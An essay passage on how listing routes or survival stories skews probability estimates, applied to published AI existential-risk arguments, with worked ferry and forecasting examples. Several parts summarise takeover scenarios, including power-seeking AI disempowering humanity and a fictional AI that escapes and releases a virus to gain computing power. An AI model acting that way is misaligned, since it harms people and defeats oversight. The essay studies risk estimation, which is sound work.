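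These are routes to one stage of a catastrophe, since someone must also build the AI and it must then act against people. In a later book chapter, Sotala lists routes to other stages too, such as ways an AI could acquire autonomy. The full argument is therefore a chain of steps, each with several routes.

This structure gives a much higher total than a simple chain. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step has four independent routes with a 20% chance each. Each step then has a 59% chance of happening, and all three have a 21% chance. With only one route per step, the total would be 0.8%. Small errors also change the total by more. If people judge every route at 23% instead of 20%, the total rises from 21% to 27%.

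Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, listed conditions for survival instead. In 2022 he put the chance of ruin from AI within our lifetimes above 90% and named more than a dozen things that would have to go right to prevent it. For instance, a leading developer would need enough time to make its system safe, researchers would have to spot every lethal problem in advance, and managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones. Because each condition can fail, this list unpacks catastrophe as Sotala's does.

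If survival depended on sixteen independent conditions, each with an 87% chance of being met, its probability would be 11%, so a list this long can produce a low total even when each condition is likely to be met. Soares did not multiply the probabilities, and he accepted that the conditions are correlated because they all depend on how competently the world handles AI, which makes survival more likely than the product suggests. However many problems he listed, he would not put the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about that competence. A bias in multiplying can't explain his estimate, although thinking about so many problems may still have influenced it.

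Other authors have unpacked survival rather than catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) multiplies the probabilities of six conditions for catastrophe, and the failure of any one would avert it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists ways humanity could survive.

| Argument | What it lists | Outcome it unpacks | Predicted effect on judged risk | Estimated risk |
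|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Routes to a decisive advantage for AI | Catastrophe | Higher | None given |
| Soares | Conditions for survival | Catastrophe | Higher | Above 90% |
| Carlsmith | Conditions for catastrophe | Survival | Lower | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Ways to survive | Survival | Lower | At least 5% |

The estimates fit the predictions, but this is weak evidence that the lists caused the difference. The authors chose their own formats, and someone who already expects disaster has a good reason to explain what would have to go right. They also estimated different things. Carlsmith considered one kind of catastrophe before 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues considered the next few thousand years.

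### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considered AI systems that can outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research or hacking, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, gives the chance that each condition is the first to fail.

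| Condition | Chance if the earlier conditions hold | Chance that it is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 35.0% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
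| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8.1% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the six conditional probabilities gives 5.1%, and the chances in the last column add up to the remaining 94.9%. About 70% of the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from two possibilities: that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and that making them safe isn't so hard. An error in either of these estimates would matter much more than an error in the last of the six.

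Carlsmith warned that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and his most pessimistic inputs gave about 40%. He first published the report in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to above 10% by May 2022.

He also acknowledged the problems Yudkowsky had raised about chains. Catastrophe could happen without all six conditions, so Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for other catastrophes involving power-seeking AI. But he pointed out that using fewer conditions, or asking only for the total, can hide how many things have to happen.

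To check whether the format had affected his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three conditions, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also wrote versions that listed ways for things to turn out fine, and these gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement is only weak evidence that the format didn't bias him, because he deliberately made his answers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six conditions. A proper test would use different people for each version.

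The calculation also shows how much an estimate should change when conditions come true. Someone who now regards the first two as certain would get 9.9% from Carlsmith's other four figures. Those four figures might also change, since people who have built such systems will have learned something about how hard they are to control.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues use "survival" to mean that AI doesn't cause extinction, reduce the population drastically for thousands of years, or deprive people of control over their own lives. They describe four ways in which this could happen:

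- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every slice. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on through all four. This calculation has the same structure as Carlsmith's chain of six conditions.

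The authors then calculate the risk for several imaginary people, whose estimates for each story assume that the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
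| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but those chances are 34.4% and 99.99%, which differ by only a factor of about three. They also miscalculate the risk for someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%. They put it at between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

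Neither slip affects their main argument, which is that estimating the risk at below 5% takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To estimate the risk at under 5%, they must give alignment and oversight more than a 75% chance of saving humanity if it does.

Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories about its destruction, and they name four ways it could. If naming a possibility adds support for it, this should lower readers' estimates of the risk. A high estimate reached this way can't be attributed to a list of disasters.

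But the authors also argue against the stories they name. They say that a worldwide ban would require rival countries to give up the benefits of advanced AI, and that oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. A reader who sees a story followed by several objections may find less support for it than someone who never saw it. Support theory predicts the effect of naming a component in a description, but not the effect of also arguing against it.

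Noise would pull both extreme totals towards the middle. With a 5% chance of misreading each memory, someone with the strong optimist's beliefs would on average judge each failure at 14% instead of 10%, which would nearly quadruple the product, from 0.01% to about 0.04%. The pessimist would judge each failure at 86% instead of 90%, which would lower the product from 66% to 55%. The moderate optimist's total would stay at 6.25%.

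### Survival stories missing from the list

If the four stories leave out a way to survive, the calculated risk is too high. In a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of many superhuman systems that keep each other in check. Even if these systems were extremely powerful, had goals that conflict with ours and were beyond human control, humanity might survive because if one system tried to take over, others could stop it.

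Cappelen and colleagues had counted such a standoff as an extreme case of oversight. They wrote that rescue by God or by aliens could also count as oversight, and that a future in which people merged with AI could count as alignment. They left it to readers to add a category for other survival stories, but saw no obvious reason why this would support strong optimism.

Dung replies that broadening a definition doesn't help. Someone who never thinks of a standoff while estimating the chance of oversight will give too low a figure, even if the definition covers standoffs. He thinks an "other stories" category has the same weakness, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. The fault-tree experiments support this, since students gave "all other problems" much too small a share.

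Dung suggests combining lists of both kinds. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, since adding a missing story would lower the estimate. A list of routes to destruction gives a lower bound, since adding a missing route would raise it. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

These bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed entries are correct. Suppose two routes that can't both happen have a 5% chance each, but someone judges each at 9.5%. The supposed lower bound is then 19%, when the true total is 10%. Similarly, someone who overrates every survival story can get an "upper bound" below the true risk. Dung's method accounts for missing entries, but it doesn't correct the tendency to overrate entries judged one at a time.

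Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the answer depends on how one divides the stories. He begins with someone who knows nothing about the four stories and gives each a 50% chance, which produces the moderate optimist's risk of 6.25%. Some oversight methods would rely on aligned AI to monitor AI, so they fail if alignment fails.

Suppose half of the chance of oversight comes from methods that depend on alignment. If alignment fails, the chance of oversight is then 25% instead of 50%, and the risk rises to 9.4%. This is a 50% increase, not the roughly 33% that Grossi reports. He also considers methods that work by banning the research. If a third of the chance of oversight depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk reaches 10.4%.

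Adding a category for other survival stories lowers the estimated risk instead. If that category also gets a 50% chance, the risk halves to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%.

| How the person divides the possibilities | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|
| Four stories | 6.25% |
| Four stories, half of oversight depending on alignment | 9.4% |
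| Four stories, two-thirds of oversight depending on alignment or a ban | 10.4% |
| Four stories and one category for all others | 3.1% |
| Four stories and four others | 0.39% |

The highest figure is almost 27 times the lowest, although the person has learned nothing about how likely any single story is. This is partition dependence, and Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning the extra category a number. His conclusion applies best to someone with no evidence about the individual stories, since people who have such evidence can rely on it, as the MBA students partly did for the NASDAQ.

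The increase to 9.4% also depends on how the person arrived at 50%. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance of oversight if alignment has failed. Someone who answered that question correctly has already excluded methods that need aligned AI, and should not exclude them again. Grossi's correction applies to people who instead gave the chance of oversight as it looks today. That mistake is easy to make in any chain.

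Grossi adds that a failed attempt at one story can make another more likely to fail, which raises the total risk. If a ban stopped funding but someone built powerful AI anyway, safety research might have fallen behind, and the AI might treat humanity as a threat because people had tried to stop it from being built.

### One AI project and many

Even if a catastrophe from any single AI project requires a chain of steps, the world may run many such projects, and any one of them could cause it. One version of this argument multiplies four conditions for the first project:

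- The system has goals that give it a reason to seize power: 35%
- Its developers fail to align it: 25%
- It gains access to resources in the outside world: 75%
- It is powerful enough to succeed: 80%

This gives a risk of 5.25% for the first project, and the same argument gives a total of about 25% for all projects. If every project carried the same independent risk, between five and six projects would produce that total. There could be many more projects than that, but developers may learn from each one, and a project is more likely to be handled safely if the previous one was.

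Combining the two formats may limit the inflation from a long list. Suppose six independent projects each have a 5.25% risk of causing a catastrophe, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe 28%. Suppose also that people have a 5% chance of misreading each memory. Someone who estimated the four conditions for each project and multiplied them would get 5.6% per project and 29% for all six, because the errors in the low and high estimates nearly cancel. Someone who answered a single question about each project would get 9.7% per project and 46% for all six.

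This advantage depends on having a mix of likely and unlikely conditions, and on the person correctly adjusting each estimate for the earlier ones.

### Overlap and misjudgment in the same total

A total can also be too high because the routes overlap. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups bad outcomes from AI into five families. In the first four, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe, humans could lose control of AI, a few people could seize power, or authoritarian countries could come to dominate democracies. The fifth, "hot mess", covers disasters caused by many factors together, with no single event to blame. The essay describes the families as overlapping and gives no probabilities for them.

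Suppose a reader gives each of the five families a 6% chance and adds them up to get 30%. This total counts some futures twice, such as one in which a country uses AI to dominate its rivals and then loses control of the AI. If the five families were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94^5, or 27%.

The reader may also have overrated each family. If noise with d = 0.02 raised each estimate to 6%, the noise model's formula gives a true probability of (0.06 − 0.02)/0.96, or about 4.2%. Five independent families at 4.2% each have a combined chance of 19%.

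Common causes reduce the total further. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments fail to control AI at all, and each family has a 21% chance in that case and no chance otherwise. Each family still has about a 4.2% chance overall, but disasters are more likely to occur together, so the chance of at least one falls to about 14%.

| How the reader combines the five families | Total |
|---|---|
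| Adds five estimates of 6% | 30% |
| Treats them as independent | 27% |
| Also corrects for noise of 0.02 | 19% |
| Also allows for the common cause | 14% |

Only the correction for noise concerns a bias in judging probabilities. The other two corrections concern how the routes relate to each other, so they would apply even if the reader had judged every family perfectly. Someone who finds that a total is too high can't conclude that unpacking caused it until they have allowed for overlap.

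The correction is also very sensitive to the amount of noise, because the estimates are so small. If d is 0.05, a judgment of 6% implies a true probability of 1.1%, and the five independent families total 5%. The causes-of-death example implied a d of 0.075, but the 6% estimates can't have contained that much noise, because they are lower than 0.075. The amount of noise in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how far to lower a particular AI forecast.

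### Separate estimates and overall impressions

Many lists of AI risks never reach a numerical total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty through narratives and multiple scenarios, without explicit probabilities. Without probabilities, these analyses are hard to use for setting limits on acceptable risk or deciding which safety measures to put first. Others see a danger in relying only on probabilities, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, promotes additional tools for handling uncertainty.

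Listing the ways an event could happen and then asking for one overall probability raises estimates much less reliably than adding up separate estimates for each way. Sotala's list is therefore less likely to inflate a reader's estimate if they read all the scenarios and judge the overall risk once than if they score each route and add the scores.

A direct test would ask people for the total risk from AI as well as the risk from each route. None of the arguments described here includes such a test, but expert surveys and forecasting tournaments could run one by adding a few questions. They could randomly assign people to judge the total before or after the routes, to see whether thinking about the routes first changes their estimate of the total.

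The example with five families shows what such a survey might find. If the families are independent, each has a true chance of 4.2%, and d is 0.02, people asked once for the total would answer 20% on average, while their separate answers would combine to 27%. With the common cause, their average answer to the single question would be 15%, but their separate answers would still combine to 27%. The gap would grow from 7 to 12 percentage points even though people misjudged each family by the same amount.

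To measure bias, the survey would have to remove the overlap between families. It could ask how likely each family is to be the first to cause a catastrophe, and include an option for causes not on the list. A person's answers should then add up to their overall probability of catastrophe. A higher sum would be evidence of subadditivity.

### Unfamiliar routes and far-fetched ones

A list may raise people's estimates because it includes a route they had overlooked. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single extremely powerful system, through smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse. Someone who has imagined only a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine gives this possibility no weight, so reading about it should raise their estimate.

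Adding up the risks of separate disruptions would miss this possibility too. Each disruption might be survivable by itself, so none would appear on a list where every route is enough to cause catastrophe on its own. Interactions like this can make the true total higher than the list implies, even when its entries overlap.

In the fault-tree experiments, an incomplete list also lowered people's estimates for the whole event. If people neglect unfamiliar AI risks in the same way, a short list will make their total too low. Fischhoff and colleagues could compare each pruned tree with a fuller one, but nobody has a full list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it is harder to tell how much a given list leaves out.

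How much reading about a new route should raise a person's total depends on what they had already set aside for unknown routes. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10%, of which 4% is for routes they haven't thought of. They then read about a gradual collapse and give it a 3% chance. If this is one of the unknown routes, the 4% should fall to 1% and the total should stay at 10%. If they keep the full 4% and add 3% for gradual collapse, the total rises to 13% because they have counted that route twice.

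If forecasters had set nothing aside for unlisted routes, raising the total from 10% to 13% would correct an omission. A single estimate of 10% doesn't show how much they set aside, so they would need to state that amount separately, both before and after reading a longer list.

Some people give the unlisted routes plenty of weight. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* guesses that if AI turns out badly, "hot mess" will probably be the best description of what went wrong. This is the opposite of the students' neglect of "all other problems". But "hot mess" includes combinations of the named families as well as causes outside them, so it isn't a pure residual category. The essay also describes how such a disaster could unfold, which makes it easier to imagine than an entry called "other".

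Adding scenarios can also lower readers' estimate of the overall probability if they find the added scenarios weak. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI called Sable that escapes and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it more computing power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* judges this story much less realistic than AI 2027, in which each generation of AI helps build a more powerful and less trustworthy successor.

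A reader who thinks first of Sable and finds the story implausible may judge loss of control less likely than they would have with no example. Unlikely examples lowered the estimates of the students who read about Sarah and her pets, but those students were judging everyday matters and already had typical examples in mind. Someone who has never thought about how AI could cause a catastrophe may have no better example for Sable to displace, so the story could raise their estimate.

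Evidence that people neglect unlisted causes and evidence that weak examples lower judgments can both apply to the same list. A reader who gives ten far-fetched scenarios 1% each may raise the total by as much as 10 percentage points. A reader who sees the same scenarios but estimates only the overall risk may give a lower figure than if they had seen no list. Removing the far-fetched entries would reduce both effects, but it could also remove a serious risk that seems far-fetched only because few people have studied it.

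## Whether listing brings judgments closer to the truth

When listing raises someone's estimate, the new estimate is more accurate only if the old one was too low. Researchers can check this only with questions that have known answers. Estimates of how long a task will take work well because researchers can time the task, and people usually expect to finish sooner than they do.

### How long a task will take

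In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Some first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for. Those who made a list gave longer estimates overall, as Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*.

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report that listing also reduced the bias in Kruger and Evans's predictions. Bias is the average gap between predicted and actual times, so it can shrink without individual predictions becoming more accurate. If two tasks take 10 days each, predictions of 5 and 15 days have no bias, but each is 5 days off.

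Results from other studies are mixed. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin cite two 1997 studies, by Byram and by Connolly and Dean, in which similar strategies didn't help. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, agree about Byram but count Connolly and Dean's study among those where listing helped. Listing also seems to have less effect when a task has few parts or lies far in the future. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, attributes the weaker effect for distant tasks to people thinking about their steps more abstractly. Carney (2023) found that listing lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than a lack of knowledge, but had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

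A list can even make people more optimistic. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. Students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which are quick jobs, than when it mentioned no details. Estimates were longest when the question mentioned special phonetic characters, which take longer to insert, but they weren't reliably longer than those given without details. Nobody did the formatting, so the experiment can't show which estimates were most accurate. But people who already underestimate how long a task will take would be further off if reading about the easy parts shortened their estimates.

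The order in which people think about the steps also affects their predictions. In all four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned a task backwards, starting with the last step, predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards or in any order they liked. The fourth experiment also recorded when people actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Everyone had made a plan, so the improvement can't have come just from thinking about the steps. The backward planners' answers to other questions suggest that they paid more attention to interruptions and obstacles.

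### Adding up separate times

Adding separate estimates can replace one error with another. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, without telling them that questions about time would follow. The participants then estimated how long each part had taken and, immediately afterwards, the whole study.

| Part | Median estimate | Actual time |
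|---|---|---|
| Song | 2.95 minutes | 2.83 minutes |
| News report | 3.08 minutes | 2.95 minutes |
| Questionnaire | 5.00 minutes | 4.01 minutes (median) |
| Whole study | 10.93 minutes | 12.10 minutes (median) |

People estimated the time taken by each of three parts of a study, and then by the whole study. On average, the three estimates added up to more than the true total, while the single estimate fell short of it by about as much. The single estimate should have been higher than the sum, because the whole study also included time spent reading instructions between the parts. People didn't use the three times they had just given to work out the total.

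The order of the parts also had an effect. People tended to overestimate the length of the news report, and those who heard it first also gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole study. Roy and colleagues suggest that the first estimate anchored the later ones. If so, a list could lengthen an estimate because people start with a small part and overestimate its length, even if the list reminds no one of a forgotten step. In a later experiment, the researchers told people the correct length of the first of several short films. This shifted the errors in the other estimates but didn't make all of them more accurate.

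### Scenarios about Canada and Japan

Scenario consultants advise clients to imagine a wide range of futures, partly as a cure for overconfidence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this advice by having political experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for the Canadian outcomes was 158% afterwards.

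Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an expert raised the probability of an event from 10% to 25% and it didn't happen, the squared error would rise from 0.01 to about 0.06.

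Listing possibilities most affected the topic specialists whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas. Foxes generally forecast better than hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory, but hedgehogs were less affected here because they tend to dismiss odd possibilities. Specialist knowledge may have strengthened the effect, since someone who knows Canadian politics can easily think of reasons why Alberta might leave.

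Two topics are too few to show that scenarios usually harm forecasts. If Canada had broken up, experts who had raised their probability of a break-up might have scored better. But probabilities that total 158% instead of 100% are wrong whatever happens.

Thinking about scenarios doesn't necessarily have this effect if people also check that their probabilities add up. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a later forecasting project whose participants received less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. The scenario training covered best and worst cases and what might drive events, and also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must total 100%. Collins calls the project a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgments. The participants learned several things at once, so the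 rule about totals may not explain the improvement.

### When a list helps and when it harms

Suppose a ferry is late on 20% of crossings: 10% because of weather, 6% because of engine trouble and 4% because of crew shortages. A passenger has good evidence for all these figures but gives equal shares a weight of 0.2, as in the ignorance prior account. If the choice is just between "late" and "on time", the passenger's probability of a delay is

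0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

If the three causes of delay have their own entries, delays make up three of the four cases, and the answer rises to

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 20% = 31%

The passenger had forgotten nothing, so the list only made the estimate worse.

Now suppose that a second ferry is late on 60% of crossings, but its passenger has forgotten about crew shortages, which account for 40 of those 60 percentage points. This passenger also starts with an answer of 26%, based on the remaining 20. With the same list of causes, the answer becomes

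0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 60% = 63%

This is very close to the truth. The two passengers gave the same first answer and read the same list, but the list helped only the one who had forgotten an important cause. Christmas shopping may resemble the second ferry, because people can easily forget someone they need a gift for. Researchers could distinguish the two situations by asking people to write down every cause they can think of before showing them the list.

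Far-fetched entries make judgments less accurate because people give some probability even to a cause with no evidence behind it. If someone adds six such causes to the first ferry's list, each gets 0.2 × 1/10 = 2%, and the total for delays rises to 34%. If the passenger judges each of the six separately against its own negation, each gets 10%, and together they add 60 percentage points.

### Changing the list before people answer

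One remedy is to describe both sides in equal detail, so that "late" gains no advantage from having more entries. If the first ferry's list has three causes of delay, it could also have three ways of being on time, such as arriving early, exactly on schedule or a minute or two behind it. Delays then make up half of the six cases, and the passenger's answer falls from 31% to 26%. The answer is still too high because an equal share of 50% is far above the true 20%.

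It works better to divide the possibilities into cases of similar probability. If "late" is one case and four kinds of on-time arrival have a 20% chance each, the equal share for "late" is also 20%, and so is the passenger's answer. Of course, nobody can draw this list perfectly without already knowing the probabilities. But the first answer of 26% can serve as a rough guide. It suggests one case for "late" and three for "on time", each with a probability of about a quarter. The passenger's new answer is then

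0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 20% = 21%

This remedy requires possibilities that people can divide sensibly. Arrival times are easy to split into ranges, but the ways a new technology could turn out well are harder to divide into equally likely cases.

Another option is to average the answers from several lists. The two-case list gave 26%, the list with three causes of delay 31%, and the list with three kinds of on-time arrival 21%, for an average of 26%. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one list, but it can't correct an error that all the lists share. If every list divides delays more finely than on-time arrivals, the average will also be too high.

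### Using differences between answers

Clemen and Ulu's method corrects the judged probabilities instead of the list of possibilities. It uses a property they call interior additivity, which follows if each judged probability is a weighted average of what the evidence suggests and an equal share for each listed possibility. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* reports preliminary evidence that this simple method reduces partition dependence.

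If the first ferry's passenger judges each event against its own negation, there are two cases every time, so each answer contains 0.2 × 50% = 10 percentage points that have nothing to do with the evidence. The passenger gives 14.8% to engine trouble and 22.8% to "weather or engine trouble". Subtracting one from the other removes the 10 points:

22.8% − 14.8% = 8%

This is the evidence-based 10% for weather, multiplied by 0.8. The passenger can find a difference like this for every case:

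- engine trouble: "weather or engine trouble" minus "weather", or 22.8% − 18% = 4.8%
- crew shortages: "engine trouble or crew shortages" minus "engine trouble", or 18% − 14.8% = 3.2%
- on time: "on time or engine trouble" minus "engine trouble", or 78.8% − 14.8% = 64%

The four differences add up to 80%. Dividing each by 0.8 gives 10%, 6%, 4% and 80%, exactly what the evidence supports. This works without knowing the weight on equal shares beforehand, because the total of the differences determines it.

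The correction is perfect here because the passenger's answers follow the model exactly. Real answers also contain random errors, which matter more when the difference between two answers is small. If the passenger put the probability of "weather or engine trouble" at 24.8% instead of 22.8%, the corrected probability of a delay would be about 24% instead of 20%. The method also takes more work, because people have to judge combinations as well as single cases.

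### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

If the passenger has judged only the four separate cases, the answers add up to 120%. Karvetski, Mandel and colleagues adjust a person's judgments to the nearest coherent set, the one that obeys the rules of probability and requires the smallest changes, rather than making the obvious correction of dividing each answer by 1.2. If we measure the changes by their squares, each answer loses the same number of points. The excess here is 20 points, so each of the four loses 5. If that would push an answer below zero, it becomes zero and the others lose more to make up the difference.

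| Case | Evidence alone | Separate judgments | Divided by 1.2 | Nearest coherent set | Interior additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% | 10% |
| Engine trouble | 6% | 14.8% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 6% |
| Crew shortages | 4% | 13.2% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 4% |
| On time | 80% | 74.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 80% |
| All delays | 20% | 46.0% | 38.3% | 31.0% | 20% |

Moving to the nearest coherent set improves the Brier score whatever happens. If n answers add up to T, and none of them falls below zero, the sum of their squared errors always shrinks by

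(T − 1)² / n

All sets of n numbers that add up to 1 lie on a flat surface. Every possible outcome lies on it too, because exactly one case comes true and counts as 1, while the others count as 0. If a person's judgments don't add up to 1, moving them to the nearest point on the surface brings them closer to every point on it, including the outcome that occurs.

For the ferry, the improvement is 0.2²/4 = 0.01. If the ferry is on time, the sum of the squared errors falls by about 7%, from 0.139 to 0.129. Dividing by 1.2 does not guarantee an improvement. In this case it would raise the sum to 0.197, because it lowers "on time" the most, and that was the only answer that was already too low.

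Neither correction shows how the passenger would have answered without a list. In the nearest coherent set, the probability of delays is 31%, the same as the passenger gave when all four cases were on one list. It is 26% with the two-case list and 34% with the list that includes six far-fetched causes. The probabilities on each list add up to 100%, so checking the total can't show which list is best. The decision analysts in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* had the same problem.

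Rescaling can't restore a forgotten cause either. If crew shortages are missing from the second ferry's list, a total of 100% just means that the passenger has assigned the probability of a crew shortage to other causes.

### Why some researchers distrust the numbers altogether

These corrections assume that people have useful evidence for the computation to recover. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that forecasters have very little such evidence when they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. They can't work from past cases, as car insurers do, because nothing similar has happened, and they have no theory like the physics that scientists use to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan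 and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

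It is hard to tell from past accuracy which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for there to be a 95% chance that the first scored better. The same kind of floor inflates the total probability of a long list of unlikely routes, and an ordinary track record is too short to reveal it.

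The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that the two people forecast different events, so luck in the choice of events hides the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 forecasts would be enough to detect the difference. That is still far more than anyone could make about rare disasters, so the conclusion holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty when an event that a forecaster called impossible happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to err on the high side. These arguments don't show how large the error is. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments basing costly policies on numbers that nobody can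 justify to the public, not to forecasting as research.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much people don't know. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. You might still put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one.

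Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance. These measures come from Shafer's theory of belief functions. Like a range from 0% to 100%, they let someone with no evidence give an answer that doesn't depend on how many routes are listed.

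He applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. The two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

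Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence on either side, which leaves ignorance out. If we instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the sceptics' figure becomes 25% and the worried group's 50%. The gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold, so its size depends on how we treat ignorance. The researchers didn't ask either group about its ignorance, so the figures in the table show only what is possible.

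Combining experts' judgments requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that people may judge Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability because they have had less practice. He mainly aims to make uncertainty easier to explain.

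### Decisions still need some weighting

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against each outcome. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) defend forecasts of one-off events more directly. They point out that policy decisions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or reduce a nuclear stockpile, already rest on beliefs about such events, and argue that better methods can make geopolitical forecasts more accurate. Their case is strongest for questions that resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from the results, which isn't possible for questions about extinction.

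Someone who refuses to give a number still has to act. Suppose missing a connection would cost the ferry passenger $100, and an earlier ferry that is sure to arrive in time costs $25 more. The earlier ferry is worth the money only if the chance of a delay is above 25%. A passenger who stays with the later one is acting as if the chance were lower, even if they never estimate it.

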